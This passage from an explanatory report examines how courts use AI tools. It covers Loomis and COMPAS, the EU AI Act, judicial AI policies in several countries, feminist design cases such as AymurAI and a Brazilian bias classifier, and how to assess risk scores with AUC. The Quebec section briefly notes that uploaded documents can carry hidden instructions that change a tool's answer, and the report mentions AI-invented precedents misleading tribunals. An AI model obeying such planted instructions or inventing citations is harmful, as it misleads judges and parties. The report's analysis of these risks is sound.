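Bradley wanted courts to update these warnings as new evidence came in, so a court should not simply copy the 2016 list.

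Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may *consider* a score but not *rely* on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that the Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS. The court had refused a brief from Northpointe, then asked the lawyers questions they mostly could not answer.

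Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. This assurance is a weak safeguard because nobody can rerun the hearing without the score, and judges may not know how much it influenced them. If the score made no difference, it is also unclear what purpose it served.

The decision binds Wisconsin's lower courts but not courts in other states. As Bradley noted, Kentucky law goes further and requires sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment. The case concerned sentencing, so a court that wants to use a risk score in bail hearings needs separate authority.

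### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates a tool before it is used in a case. Its strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which for courts are helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a set of facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, also count. The category is wide enough to cover both a legal research assistant and software that recommends an outcome.

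Purely ancillary administrative work falls outside the category. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give anonymising judgments and communication between staff as examples. Article 6 can still exempt a tool within Annex III from the high-risk duties if the tool poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The exemption covers tools that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, spot departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or only prepare for an assessment.

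Software that corrects the spelling in a finished judgment would probably qualify for the exception. Summaries are harder to classify because what a summary omits can sway the judge, even though a vendor may call it "preparatory". A vendor that claims the exception has to document its reasons, and the court should ask to read them before it signs a contract.

Risk scores are very unlikely to qualify for the exception, because Article 6 denies it to any listed system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to predict their behaviour. Article 5 also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A court would also have to check whether a simple points sheet like the PSA meets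 the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires some capacity to infer outputs from inputs.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard it or stop the system. Under Article 26, the court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They need not all be judges, and Banks found the task too big for judges alone. Technical staff could track error rates across hundreds of cases while the judge decides whether to follow the output in a particular case.

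Article 26 also requires the court to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If a decision based on the system's output significantly affects someone, Article 86 entitles that person to an explanation of the system's role.

A court must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses the system. It has to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. For a summarising tool, the court might list defendants whose papers are handwritten or in a minority language, since the software may misread those more often. The assessment is useful, but the court does not have to show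 that judges decide better with the tool than without it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Courts fall under the earlier date, which covers the uses in Annex III. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. A court that buys a tool now will probably still be using it in December 2027, so the contract should oblige the vendor to supply what the Act will require.

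### What recent judicial policies permit

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, says AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Under the safeguards reported in Scottish Legal News's *England* (2026), AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges must check and approve any AI-generated material and may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. Pilots have tried AI for summaries, transcripts, chronologies and document analysis. A steering group must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

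The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which is for individual judges. Under this guidance, as the law firm Wiggin summarised it in *AI and the Judiciary*, AI may be helpful for condensing long texts and for administrative work, but judges should not use it for legal research or analysis. Legal research is the most common use of AI among the American federal judges whom Jaitley and colleagues surveyed. English judges have no general duty to disclose their use of AI. The first version of the guidance, from December 2023, stated that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

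Quebec is stricter. The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which the province's chief judges signed on 31 August 2026, advise against using generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, choosing an outcome, or writing any part of the reasons. Judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written. However, CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that the courts advise against giving a tool any draft judgment because of the risk to confidentiality.

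Quebec judges may also ask for a search within documents they supply, a chronology of facts they have already identified, or a strictly descriptive summary. The guidelines distinguish *descriptive selection*, which reports who said what and in what order, from *normative selection*, which involves deciding what is relevant or credible and is reserved for the judge. This distinction works well for search but less well for summaries, because a two-page summary of a 200-page file must omit most of it, and choosing what to omit means judging what is relevant.

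Confidentiality further limits the permitted uses. Judges should not give a tool their notes on a pending case, identifiable data, or anything protected by law or a court order. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. Judges should also inspect the parties' documents before uploading them, since a document can contain hidden instructions that change the tool's answer. One particularly good recommendation in the checklist is that judges form their own analysis before they open the tool and keep a record of it.

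Quebec's courts are this cautious partly because they have no approved, secure tool of their own and because a Quebec decision cited non-existent cases, as La Presse reported in March 2026. Yet a year earlier, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) described a trial that let about 20 judges use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, though not for deliberation. The courts plan to review the guidelines periodically and may change them if, for example, they get a secure tool.

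In *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, Pakistan's Supreme Court discussed AI as one remedy for long court delays. The case, in which a man tried to evict his brother from a house in Lahore for unpaid rent, had lasted more than seven years. The court heard it on 13 March 2025 and issued its judgment on 11 April, according to Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency* (2025).

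The High Court of Sindh's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025) summarises the ruling that AI may help with legal research, case management and drafting decisions, but must never replace human judgment or discretion. The judges warned about invented references and automation bias, and asked national bodies to write guidelines. They also recommended AI for allocating cases to judges, a use that has caused a legal dispute in Poland.

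The US federal judiciary leaves most decisions about AI use to individual courts. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described the judiciary's interim guidance of 31 July 2025 in a letter to the Senate. The guidance cautions judges and staff against delegating decisions to AI, urges extreme caution when using it on novel legal questions, and recommends independently verifying all output. Under the guidance, they should also consider whether and to whom to disclose their use of AI. The guidance encourages each court to define the tasks for which people may use approved tools.

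The same letter describes a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It concerns machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, so it would not regulate a tool that a judge uses in chambers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving their rulemaking project, so courts should not wait for national rules.

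UNESCO published its final guidelines in December 2025. The CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a reference point for national and local rules, covering everything from procurement to evaluation and keeping human judgement at the centre. They are most useful to a judiciary that has not yet written its own policy.

The table compares these policies with the EU AI Act.

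| | Research | Summaries | Drafting | Outcome suggestions | Disclosure to parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Advised against | Yes, if the judge checks them | Supporting text, not the judge's reasoning | AI may not determine the outcome | No general duty |
| Quebec | Only within supplied documents | Yes, if strictly descriptive | Descriptive passages only, not reasons | No | No duty |
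| Pakistan | Yes | Yes, as help with organising a case | Yes, under human review | AI may not replace the judge's decision | No rule set |
| US federal courts | Yes, with extreme caution on novel questions | Each court decides | Each court decides | AI may not make the decision | Judges should consider it |
| UNESCO | Each country decides | Each country decides | Each country decides | AI may not replace the judge | Each country decides |
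| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Yes, usually as high-risk | Yes, as high-risk unless an exception applies | Yes, as high-risk unless an exception applies | Yes, as high-risk, with the final decision left to a person | Yes, to people affected by high-risk systems |

These policies are least settled on whether AI may suggest outcomes. Most forbid AI to make the decision, which leaves open whether a judge may ask a chatbot who should win and then decide personally. Quebec comes closest to answering this, because its guidelines exclude any use that steers the outcome. The others leave each judge to determine when a suggestion has become a decision.

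The rules are also weak on disclosure. If nobody tells a defendant that the judge read an AI summary, the defense lawyer has no reason to look for what the summary left out. Only the EU AI Act gives defendants a right to know, and only for high-risk systems.

### Which rules bind and which advise

The EU Act is binding law, and *Loomis* is binding precedent in Wisconsin. Quebec's guidelines, the US federal guidance and UNESCO's guidelines are recommendations. The English position statement is judicial policy rather than legislation, although its restriction to approved tools reads as an instruction. The Pakistani Supreme Court's ruling is harder to classify. The country's constitution makes the court's statements of legal principle binding on lower courts, but the judges did not need the passages on AI to decide the eviction case, so lawyers could dispute whether those passages are binding.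 The proposal for national guidelines was only a recommendation.

American state courts can be stricter than federal ones. According to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*, every judge and employee of New York's state courts must follow the courts' interim AI policy. The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025) paired a rule of court with an advisory standard. The rule requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy for their staff and for judges' administrative work. Only the standard applies when judges are deciding cases. This protects judicial independence, but it makes the obligation weakest where a mistake would do the most harm.

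Even where rules on AI are only advisory, a higher court can overturn a judgment that relied on careless use of it. On 2 July 2026, the Supreme Court of India (2026) set aside both a company-law tribunal's judgment that relied on precedents invented by AI and the appeal judgment that upheld it. The parties lost time and money because of that mistake, regardless of the tribunal's AI policy.

Before adopting a tool, a court should list its functions separately, since one product may search, summarise, draft and recommend. A court might use such a product for all four tasks with the file of the man arrested for burglary. In Quebec, a judge could use it to search documents that contain no confidential or identifiable data, and perhaps to summarise them, but should not use the draft reasons or the recommended release level. In a US federal court, the permitted uses would depend mostly on local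 policy. In an EU country, from December 2027, the court would also need an impact assessment, trained overseers and a notice to the defendant. If the vendor cannot switch off a function that the rules exclude, the court should choose another product, because a recommendation could still influence a judge who sees it.

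## Designing a court tool on feminist and intersectional principles

Once a court knows which functions the rules allow, it can use feminist and intersectional design principles to decide what problem the tool should solve and who will help build it. *Intersectional* principles concern people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, since averages by sex or race alone can hide how these people are treated. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* points out that much work on fairness in AI looks for bias in systems that already exist. By that stage a court can adjust the tool's threshold, but it can't easily change what the vendor chose to predict.

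### Where the principles come from

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in a 1989 article, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. One of her examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so they were especially vulnerable when it later dismissed its newest workers first. The court refused to let them sue as Black women. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women before 1964, although those women were white. Similarly, a court tool's results can look acceptable for women as a whole and for Black defendants as a whole but be poor for Black women.

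Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) examines how design distributes benefits and burdens among groups, and argues that the people a design affects most should lead it. The book opens with an airport body scanner whose operator presses a button for male or female. The machine flags any body that departs from its model of that sex, and it flags Costanza-Chock, who is trans, whichever button the operator presses. This can happen without hostility from anyone at the checkpoint, because the designers provided only two buttons.

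*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restates the seven principles of the pair's 2020 book, *Data Feminism*, and proposes two more, on the environment and consent. Their feminism starts from the equality of all genders and extends to race, class and other sources of unequal power. It is also openly anti-capitalist. A court has to be fair to parties of any politics, so it can't adopt the whole programme, but it can use the questions that follow from it.

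| Principle | Meaning | Decision for the designer of a court tool |
|---|---|---|
| Examine power | Find out who gains from a system and who pays for it | Whose problem should the tool solve? |
| Challenge power | Use data to correct unequal treatment | Should the tool examine defendants, or the courts and police? |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Question categories such as male and female | What happens to someone who fits none of the boxes on the form? |
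| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Treat lived experience as a kind of knowledge | Will people who have been through the court try out the design? |
| Embrace pluralism | Combine perspectives, with priority to local and first-hand ones | Who can change the design, and how early? |
| Consider context | Treat data as the product of unequal social relations | What is left uncounted, and why? |
| Make labour visible | Recognise everyone whose work the system needs | Who labels the data and checks the output? |
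| Environment (proposed) | Count the energy, water and other resources used | Would a smaller system do? |
| Consent (proposed) | Build systems that people can agree to or reject | Who can refuse, and what does refusing cost them? |

### Four decisions before the building starts

A court may not need a tool at all, depending on whose problem it is trying to solve. A court with many missed hearings may want a score that predicts who will fail to appear. Defendants might say that the notice went to an old address or that the hearing clashed with a shift at work. In that case, reminders and a choice of times could help more than a prediction. Klein and D'Ignazio advise designers to ask first whether a technical intervention is appropriate.

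They also describe an imbalance in American housing. Landlords can buy software that rates tenants on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores, but tenants have no similar way to learn how often a landlord evicts people unfairly. Risk scores create a comparable imbalance in court. The judge sees a prediction about the defendant, while the defendant's lawyer may have no figures on how often that judge jails people with similar records.

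The next decision is who labels the data. A *label* is the answer attached to each example from which software learns, such as "new arrest" or "no new arrest". The police in effect supply that label, so a score trained on it predicts arrests, which depend partly on where officers patrol. With text, someone has to read and judge each document. Klein and D'Ignazio reject the idea that this is unskilled work, because careless labels cause errors in everything built on them. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) presents workshops in which people label data together and use the process to understand their differences. A court could learn from such disagreements too, because if two experienced lawyers can't agree whether a passage is biased, the software has no clear answer to learn.

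Designers also need to know what the records leave out. The American Bar Foundation's *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* (2026) notes growing calls to stop basing court data standards on institutional concerns such as how quickly cases close. For example, a database may record that the man arrested for burglary missed two past hearings, but not that he was in hospital for one of them.

Klein and D'Ignazio use the term "paradox of exposure" for situations where the people who would gain most from being counted can also face the greatest danger from it. A court that records migration status can check whether it treats migrants worse, but immigration officers might want those records. A court that needs such data for these checks should keep it out of the case file and restrict who can open it.

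The last decision is who can refuse. Klein and D'Ignazio cite Planned Parenthood's definition of consent as freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific, and they acknowledge criticism that it focuses too much on individuals. A defendant who fears jail can hardly agree freely to a risk assessment, since refusing may look uncooperative. A court could more realistically give a right of refusal to the people it consults during design.

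D'Ignazio saw this work in a project with activists who record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls. The activists wanted help finding news reports but resisted full automation because they thought no definition of feminicide would fit every case, and they saw their work as a way to honour the women killed. The tool detects relevant articles and leaves the rest to people.

### AymurAI in a Buenos Aires criminal court

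AymurAI applies several of these ideas in a court. The Argentine organisation DataGénero built it with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires to help courts publish data about their rulings on gender-based violence. It does not predict outcomes or advise the judge. The A+ Alliance, a feminist network, supported the project.

The tool addresses a lack of information. In *When data makes a difference* (2025), an article from the Swedish university KTH, DataGénero's co-founder Ivana Feldfeber says that records often lacked even the victim's gender. A court may have decided hundreds of domestic violence cases and still be unable to count how many involved a former partner, because the facts are scattered through the text of separate rulings.

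AymurAI extracts the relevant facts from a ruling and arranges them in a table. If a man threatened his former partner, for instance, it might suggest entries for the kind of violence and the relationship between the two. According to the A+ Alliance, court staff verify the results before the court publishes them in anonymised form. The tool also covers other violent crimes, so that researchers can compare them with gender-based violence.

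DataGénero trained AymurAI on a closed dataset from an Argentine criminal court. According to its documentation, this makes the software more accurate in that legal and cultural setting but possibly unsuitable for other countries. There are good privacy reasons for keeping rulings about abuse closed, but it means outsiders can't inspect the labels or see where they were doubtful.

To protect privacy, the court runs AymurAI on its own machines. Once installed, the tool needs no internet connection, so the data stay in the building and are not sent to companies such as OpenAI or Amazon. It uses AI, but not a large language model. Courts such as Quebec's, which lack a secure tool of their own, could find this arrangement attractive even for quite different tasks.

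Accounts of the tool's spread conflict. The 2024 documentation still described it as a prototype used only at Criminal Court 10. KTH reported in May 2025 that several Argentine criminal courts and the prosecutor's office in Costa Rica were using it. The A+ Alliance says the tool updates a public database for all the criminal courts in the city of Buenos Aires. KTH's more modest description is safer to rely on. Using the tool in Costa Rica also raises a problem described in the documentation, because prosecutors there work under different laws from the judges whose rulings trained the software. They would need to test it on their own documents first.

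The makers also report that rulings vary in quality and consistency, that some data are unavailable, and that the project depends on the cooperation of court officials and on the political climate. The documentation includes no error rate. Feldfeber says the judiciary finds the tool easy to use, which is encouraging, but she is describing her own product.

Staff can catch wrong entries by comparing each one with the ruling, but they can't recover a fact that the judge never wrote down. They may also miss a privacy problem that appears only when several entries are read together. Removing a woman's name does little to protect her if the table shows that a small court convicted a police officer of assaulting his wife in a particular month. Someone should therefore check whether a neighbour could recognise the people in a row, as well as whether the row is accurate.

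AymurAI works on finished rulings, so its adoption is not evidence that feminist design improves judges' decisions. The parts worth copying are DataGénero's practical choices to take on a narrow task, build the tool with its intended users, and leave publication to court staff.

### A Brazilian classifier for gender bias in judgments

Benatti, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias Detection in Court Decisions*, trained an AI model to classify passages from Brazilian judgments as biased or unbiased. Earlier research had found that judges at the São Paulo state court tended to give less weight to a rape victim's testimony if she did not fit their ideal of an "honest woman". Researchers had done such studies by hand, on a few hundred judgments at most, and software could cover far more.

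Benatti and colleagues collected 1,604 appeal decisions on domestic violence and 49 on parental alienation, all issued by the São Paulo court between 2012 and 2019. Parental alienation is the claim that one parent has turned a child against the other. The team considers the concept scientifically unsound and says that courts use it against women who report abuse of their children.

The researchers counted a judge's statement as biased if it rested on the judge's perceptions about gender rather than on evidence, results or the law. Benatti, who has a background in law and computer science, identified the biased passages in a random sample of 160 domestic violence decisions and in all 49 of the other decisions. Severi, a legal expert on gender and human rights, and another researcher in the field then reviewed that work. Roughly 29 of the 160 domestic violence decisions (about 18%) contained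 bias. The reviewers' expertise is a strength, but they checked existing labels instead of labelling the same decisions independently, so the study does not show how often experts would have agreed.

Because there were so few biased examples, the team created more during training by replacing words with synonyms. The team used BERTimbau, a model that other researchers had already trained on Brazilian Portuguese. It could process only short texts, so the team gave it extracts from each decision.

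The best result for domestic violence was a balanced accuracy of 88.86%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of biased passages and the share of unbiased passages that the model correctly identifies. It is useful when bias is rare. If 18% of passages were biased, a model that labeled every passage unbiased would be right 82% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

Even so, 88.86% is probably too optimistic. It is the highest score on the validation set, the passages used to compare versions of the model. The team tried eight set-ups and measured each after every one of 20 rounds of training, so some of that score may be luck. The same set-up reached 100% on its training passages, a sign that it had partly memorised them. A fair test needs decisions that played no part in training or selection, and Benatti and colleagues had set aside only a tenth of the labelled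 ones, which they say is too few for statistically significant results.

The parental alienation result, 95.83%, is based on even less data. The published breakdown of one run is consistent with a validation set of 38 passages, so one more mistake would noticeably change the score.

Applying the model to whole judgments raises a further problem, because it classes a judgment as biased if it flags any one passage. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of unbiased passages and its mistakes are independent. A judgment with 20 unbiased passages would then have a 64% chance of at least one false flag. Longer judgments would be more likely to be classed as biased simply because they have more passages.

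Benatti and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and say that people should assess its output, especially in individual cases. They warn against using it to accuse particular judges or chambers. They note that a judgment with biased language can still reach a legitimate outcome, and they did not study whether bias and outcomes were linked. After a much larger test, the tool could help researchers choose which judgments to read. A private alert to a judge who is still drafting would be closer to decision support and would need its own trial.

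### What governments adopted at the UN in March 2026

On 9 March 2026 the Commission on the Status of Women, the UN's main intergovernmental body on gender equality, adopted conclusions on access to justice that cover AI. The United Nations' *2nd plenary meeting* (2026) records 37 votes in favour, one against (the United States) and six abstentions. IBTimes UK's *US Under Trump Stands Alone Against UN Women's Rights Resolution* lists the abstaining countries as Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Mali, Mauritania and Saudi Arabia. The Commission had adopted such conclusions by consensus since 1996.

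The Commission on the Status of Women's adopted text, *Ensuring and strengthening access to justice for all women and girls* (2026), urges governments to develop and enforce rules for digital justice platforms that cover data protection, transparency and algorithmic accountability, including the elimination of gender bias. It also urges them to keep offline alternatives to online services. These are recommendations, so a defendant could not challenge a risk score only because it did not meet them.

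The Commission on the Status of Women's final text encourages justice professionals, technology providers, the private sector and civil society to work together on evidence-based design. It does not call for diverse design teams, although the first draft in January and a later revision both included the phrase "diverse teams". Global Government Forum's *Governments adopt UN agreement on women’s access to justice, following ‘contentious’ vote* (2026) mistakenly quoted the January wording as adopted.

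The later revision asked governments to break down justice data by race and ethnicity, along with sex, age, income and other characteristics. The final list omits race and ethnicity, though it leaves room for other characteristics "relevant in national contexts". This omission matters more for intersectional checks than the previous change, because a country that records sex but not race could not detect the kind of harm in Crenshaw's General Motors example.

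The United States objected to "broad language on regulation of AI", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). However, none of its eight proposed amendments concerned the paragraphs on algorithmic accountability. One would have removed the phrase "multiple and intersecting forms of discrimination", which the American delegate associated with policies that favour people for their race or gender rather than their need and merit. The Commission rejected the amendments as a package by 26 votes to one, with 14 abstentions. Egypt and Saudi Arabia said they abstained on the final text because the Commission had abandoned consensus, so their abstentions are little evidence of their views on AI.

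Such commitments are harder to implement than to adopt. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found frameworks on gender and AI in 55 countries, but evidence of implementation in only 24.

### An advocate's proposals for the same session

Caitlin Kraft-Buchman, founder of the organisation Women At The Table, calls for diverse teams in *Gender Bias in Judicial Algorithms*, an expert paper prepared for the session. She wants the teams to include gender scholars, community advocates and people the tools affect. She also recommends outside validation with public results, independent monitoring, and an individual assessment that a score can't override. A court could reasonably ask a vendor for these.

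Some of her other proposals conflict. She wants scores to exclude gender, but also wants equal error rates for every gender. Leaving it out can overstate women's risk, as the example in the discussion of *Loomis* showed, and that would make equal error rates harder to reach.

The paper is better read as advocacy than as a source of evidence. It describes HART, a police tool from Durham, England, as Dutch, although one of its notes cites a study of the "Durham HART Model". It also reports that language models detect bias in Brazilian judgments with 88.86% accuracy, but the note for that figure does not cite the study by Benatti and colleagues that contains it. The note instead cites, among other works, a dataset for recognising names and other entities in legal text. The paper uses the same note again to support a claim about how expert judges assess credibility.

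Kraft-Buchman adds that the Brazilian models revealed a pattern of judges calling women "emotional" and "vindictive". Benatti and colleagues' system could not have shown this because it only labels passages as biased or unbiased. A court that wants to use any statistic from the paper should find the original study first.

### Objections to the principles

The principles are hard to test. A vendor could claim to have "embraced pluralism" after a single meeting, and nobody could disprove it. No study described here compares tools built on these principles with similar tools built without them. Klein and D'Ignazio contrast the widely used feminicide tool with AI tools that were built without consulting users and that nobody uses. Consultation may plausibly explain the difference in uptake, but successful and failed projects differ in many other ways, and a widely used tool can still be inaccurate.

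A court can answer part of this objection by turning each principle into a requirement that a vendor could be shown to fail. For example, it could require the vendor to publish who labelled the data and how often they disagreed, what the records leave out, and which features changed after consultation. Meeting these requirements would show that the process was careful, but the court would still have to test the tool's predictions and its effect on judges.

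Participation can also be a token gesture. Klein and D'Ignazio accept this criticism, citing work by Mona Sloane and colleagues. Designers may consult people too late to change anything, give the process too little money, or take participants' knowledge and offer nothing back. Benatti and colleagues likewise warn against "participation washing". In courts, a person with a pending case may hesitate to criticise the institution that will decide it. Former defendants, public defenders and victims' organisations can speak more freely. The court should pay participants who are not already paid to take part, involve all participants before it chooses a product, and state in writing which decisions they can block.

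A harder objection to answer is that the tool may not be neutral. A court must be impartial between the parties, and a tool designed with groups that campaign for victims could look unfair to an accused man even if it worked well. Klein and D'Ignazio would reply that existing data already reflect unequal treatment, so leaving them alone is not neutral. This is a good reason to correct a known distortion in the records, but it does not justify building a preference for one side into a tool judges use to decide cases.

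Their advice to give priority to the people most affected doesn't settle the matter either, because in a bail hearing for domestic violence the accused and the complainant are both directly affected and may want opposite things. The accused could lose his job if the court overestimates the danger he poses, and the complainant could be attacked if the court underestimates it. Some defendants are also women, and in its conclusions the UN asks governments to address the needs of women facing arrest, trial and sentencing.

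The risk to neutrality depends on what the tool does. AymurAI publishes data after the judgment, so DataGénero's feminist aims need not affect any defendant's case if the data are accurate. If a judge sees a tool's output before deciding, the court should consult defence lawyers and victims' organisations on equal terms when designing the tool and give neither side control over the design. Where they disagree about which error is worse, the court or the legislature should choose openly and give its reasons.

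## Testing how well a risk score predicts

A carefully designed risk score can still predict badly, so a court should test it before any judge sees it. The test compares the scores of people released in the past with what they did after release. The arithmetic is easy for the tools most courts use, but getting the data is harder because court records omit much of it.

### Calculating a score by hand

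Suppose the man arrested for burglary is 22, has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence) and is awaiting trial for shoplifting. He missed one hearing last year and another three years ago. No court has sentenced him to jail, and the local list of violent offences does not include burglary. The table applies the point values in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to his record. A dash means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

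| Factor | His record | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent charge and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
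| Prior violent convictions | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Older missed hearings | Yes | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | | 5 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

He is one step from the top of both scales, although his only conviction is minor. Three of his seven points for a new arrest come from the shoplifting charge, and a court may still acquit him of that. If the police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have five points and a score of 4.

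The formula does not account for every good reason to miss a hearing. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a missed hearing counts if the court responded with a warrant or similar order. The manual makes exceptions for people who were in custody and for warrants withdrawn the same day, but not for people in hospital. If the defendant missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital, a judge who knows this has good reason to treat him as a lower risk than his scores indicate, since both scores would fall to 4 if that hearing were not counted.

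APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from calculating real scores by hand, to avoid human error, and requires each report to list the person's result on every factor. Under the manual, staff must also ignore anything the defendant tells them and may not score anyone while the state or national criminal records database is down.

Most risk tools in use are similarly simple, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges. The PSA's whole-number weights appear to be rounded from the results of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each fact is associated with a yes-or-no outcome. New York City's tool is a 25-point scale based on eight factors, as the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice describes in *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one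 machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods is mixed, possibly because there are so few inputs. A defence lawyer can also check the total on a points sheet by hand, an advantage Eric Loomis did not have with COMPAS.

### What the AUC measures

Researchers usually summarise a tool's performance with the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1.0 means that every reoffender scored above every non-reoffender.

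In the invented example of 100 released defendants, 25 had a new arrest and 75 did not, so there are 25 × 75 = 1,875 ways to pair someone from the first group with someone from the second. In 900 pairs, the tool rated the person with the new arrest high risk and the other low risk, and in 825 pairs, both had the same rating. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (900 + 412.5) ÷ 1,875 = 0.70.

That is a typical result for a real tool. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the tools' developers.

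In their reviews, Desmarais and her colleagues call the predictions of pretrial tools "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the performance of sentencing tools "poor to moderate", although the numbers are similar. There is no agreed scale for such labels, so a court should ignore them and convert the AUC into numbers of people.

For a court that releases 1,000 defendants, of whom 250 have a new arrest, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 could give either of these results:

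| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk, new arrest | 150 | 200 |
| Rated high risk, no new arrest | 150 | 300 |
| Rated low risk, new arrest | 100 | 50 |
| Rated low risk, no new arrest | 600 | 450 |

Each column treats the tool as having only two categories, and each gives an AUC of 0.70, so the AUC doesn't show how many people a court would restrict needlessly. The difference between the ends of the pretrial range is easier to see if the number of high-risk labels stays at 300. With an AUC of 0.64, about 128 of those 300 people would be arrested again, and with 0.73, about 161 would. Among 300 people picked at random, 75 would be arrested again.

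High-risk labels are much less reliable when the outcome is rare. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that typically fewer than 1% to 3% of released people are rearrested for a violent crime. Suppose the figure is 2%, or 20 people in 1,000, and the tool flags 60% of them along with 20% of everyone else. It then flags 12 people who are rearrested for a violent crime and 196 who are not, though its AUC is still 0.70.

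The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that used to support these tools, called for abolishing them in 2020 and described their predictions as "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that the tools predict violent arrests much better than chance, and that they should be compared with an unaided judge who has a few minutes per case. The example fits both views. People with the flag are nearly three times as likely as the average defendant to be arrested for a violent offense, yet 94% of them will not be. A 6% risk may justify an extra check-in, but it is a poor reason to jail someone.

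The AUC also does not measure calibration. If a vendor halved every stated risk, everyone would keep their place in the ranking and the AUC would not change. Fazel and colleagues found calibration figures in only two of the 36 studies in their full review, both for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. The tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 people who reoffended in one study and 130 for every 100 in the other, though the second gap could have been due to chance.

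A court should also look at who did the study. AUCs were typically higher in small studies and in those the tool's developers helped write. Even among the 16 larger independent studies, Fazel and colleagues rated 14 at high risk of bias, though they acknowledge their checklist, designed for medicine, may be too strict for crime data.

### Arrests are not offences

The PSA's "new criminal arrest" includes a citation or a summons, and it counts even if prosecutors later drop the charge. Many offences, however, never lead to an arrest. Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that researchers wrongly treat arrest records as facts about individuals, when the records also reflect how the police deal with different groups.

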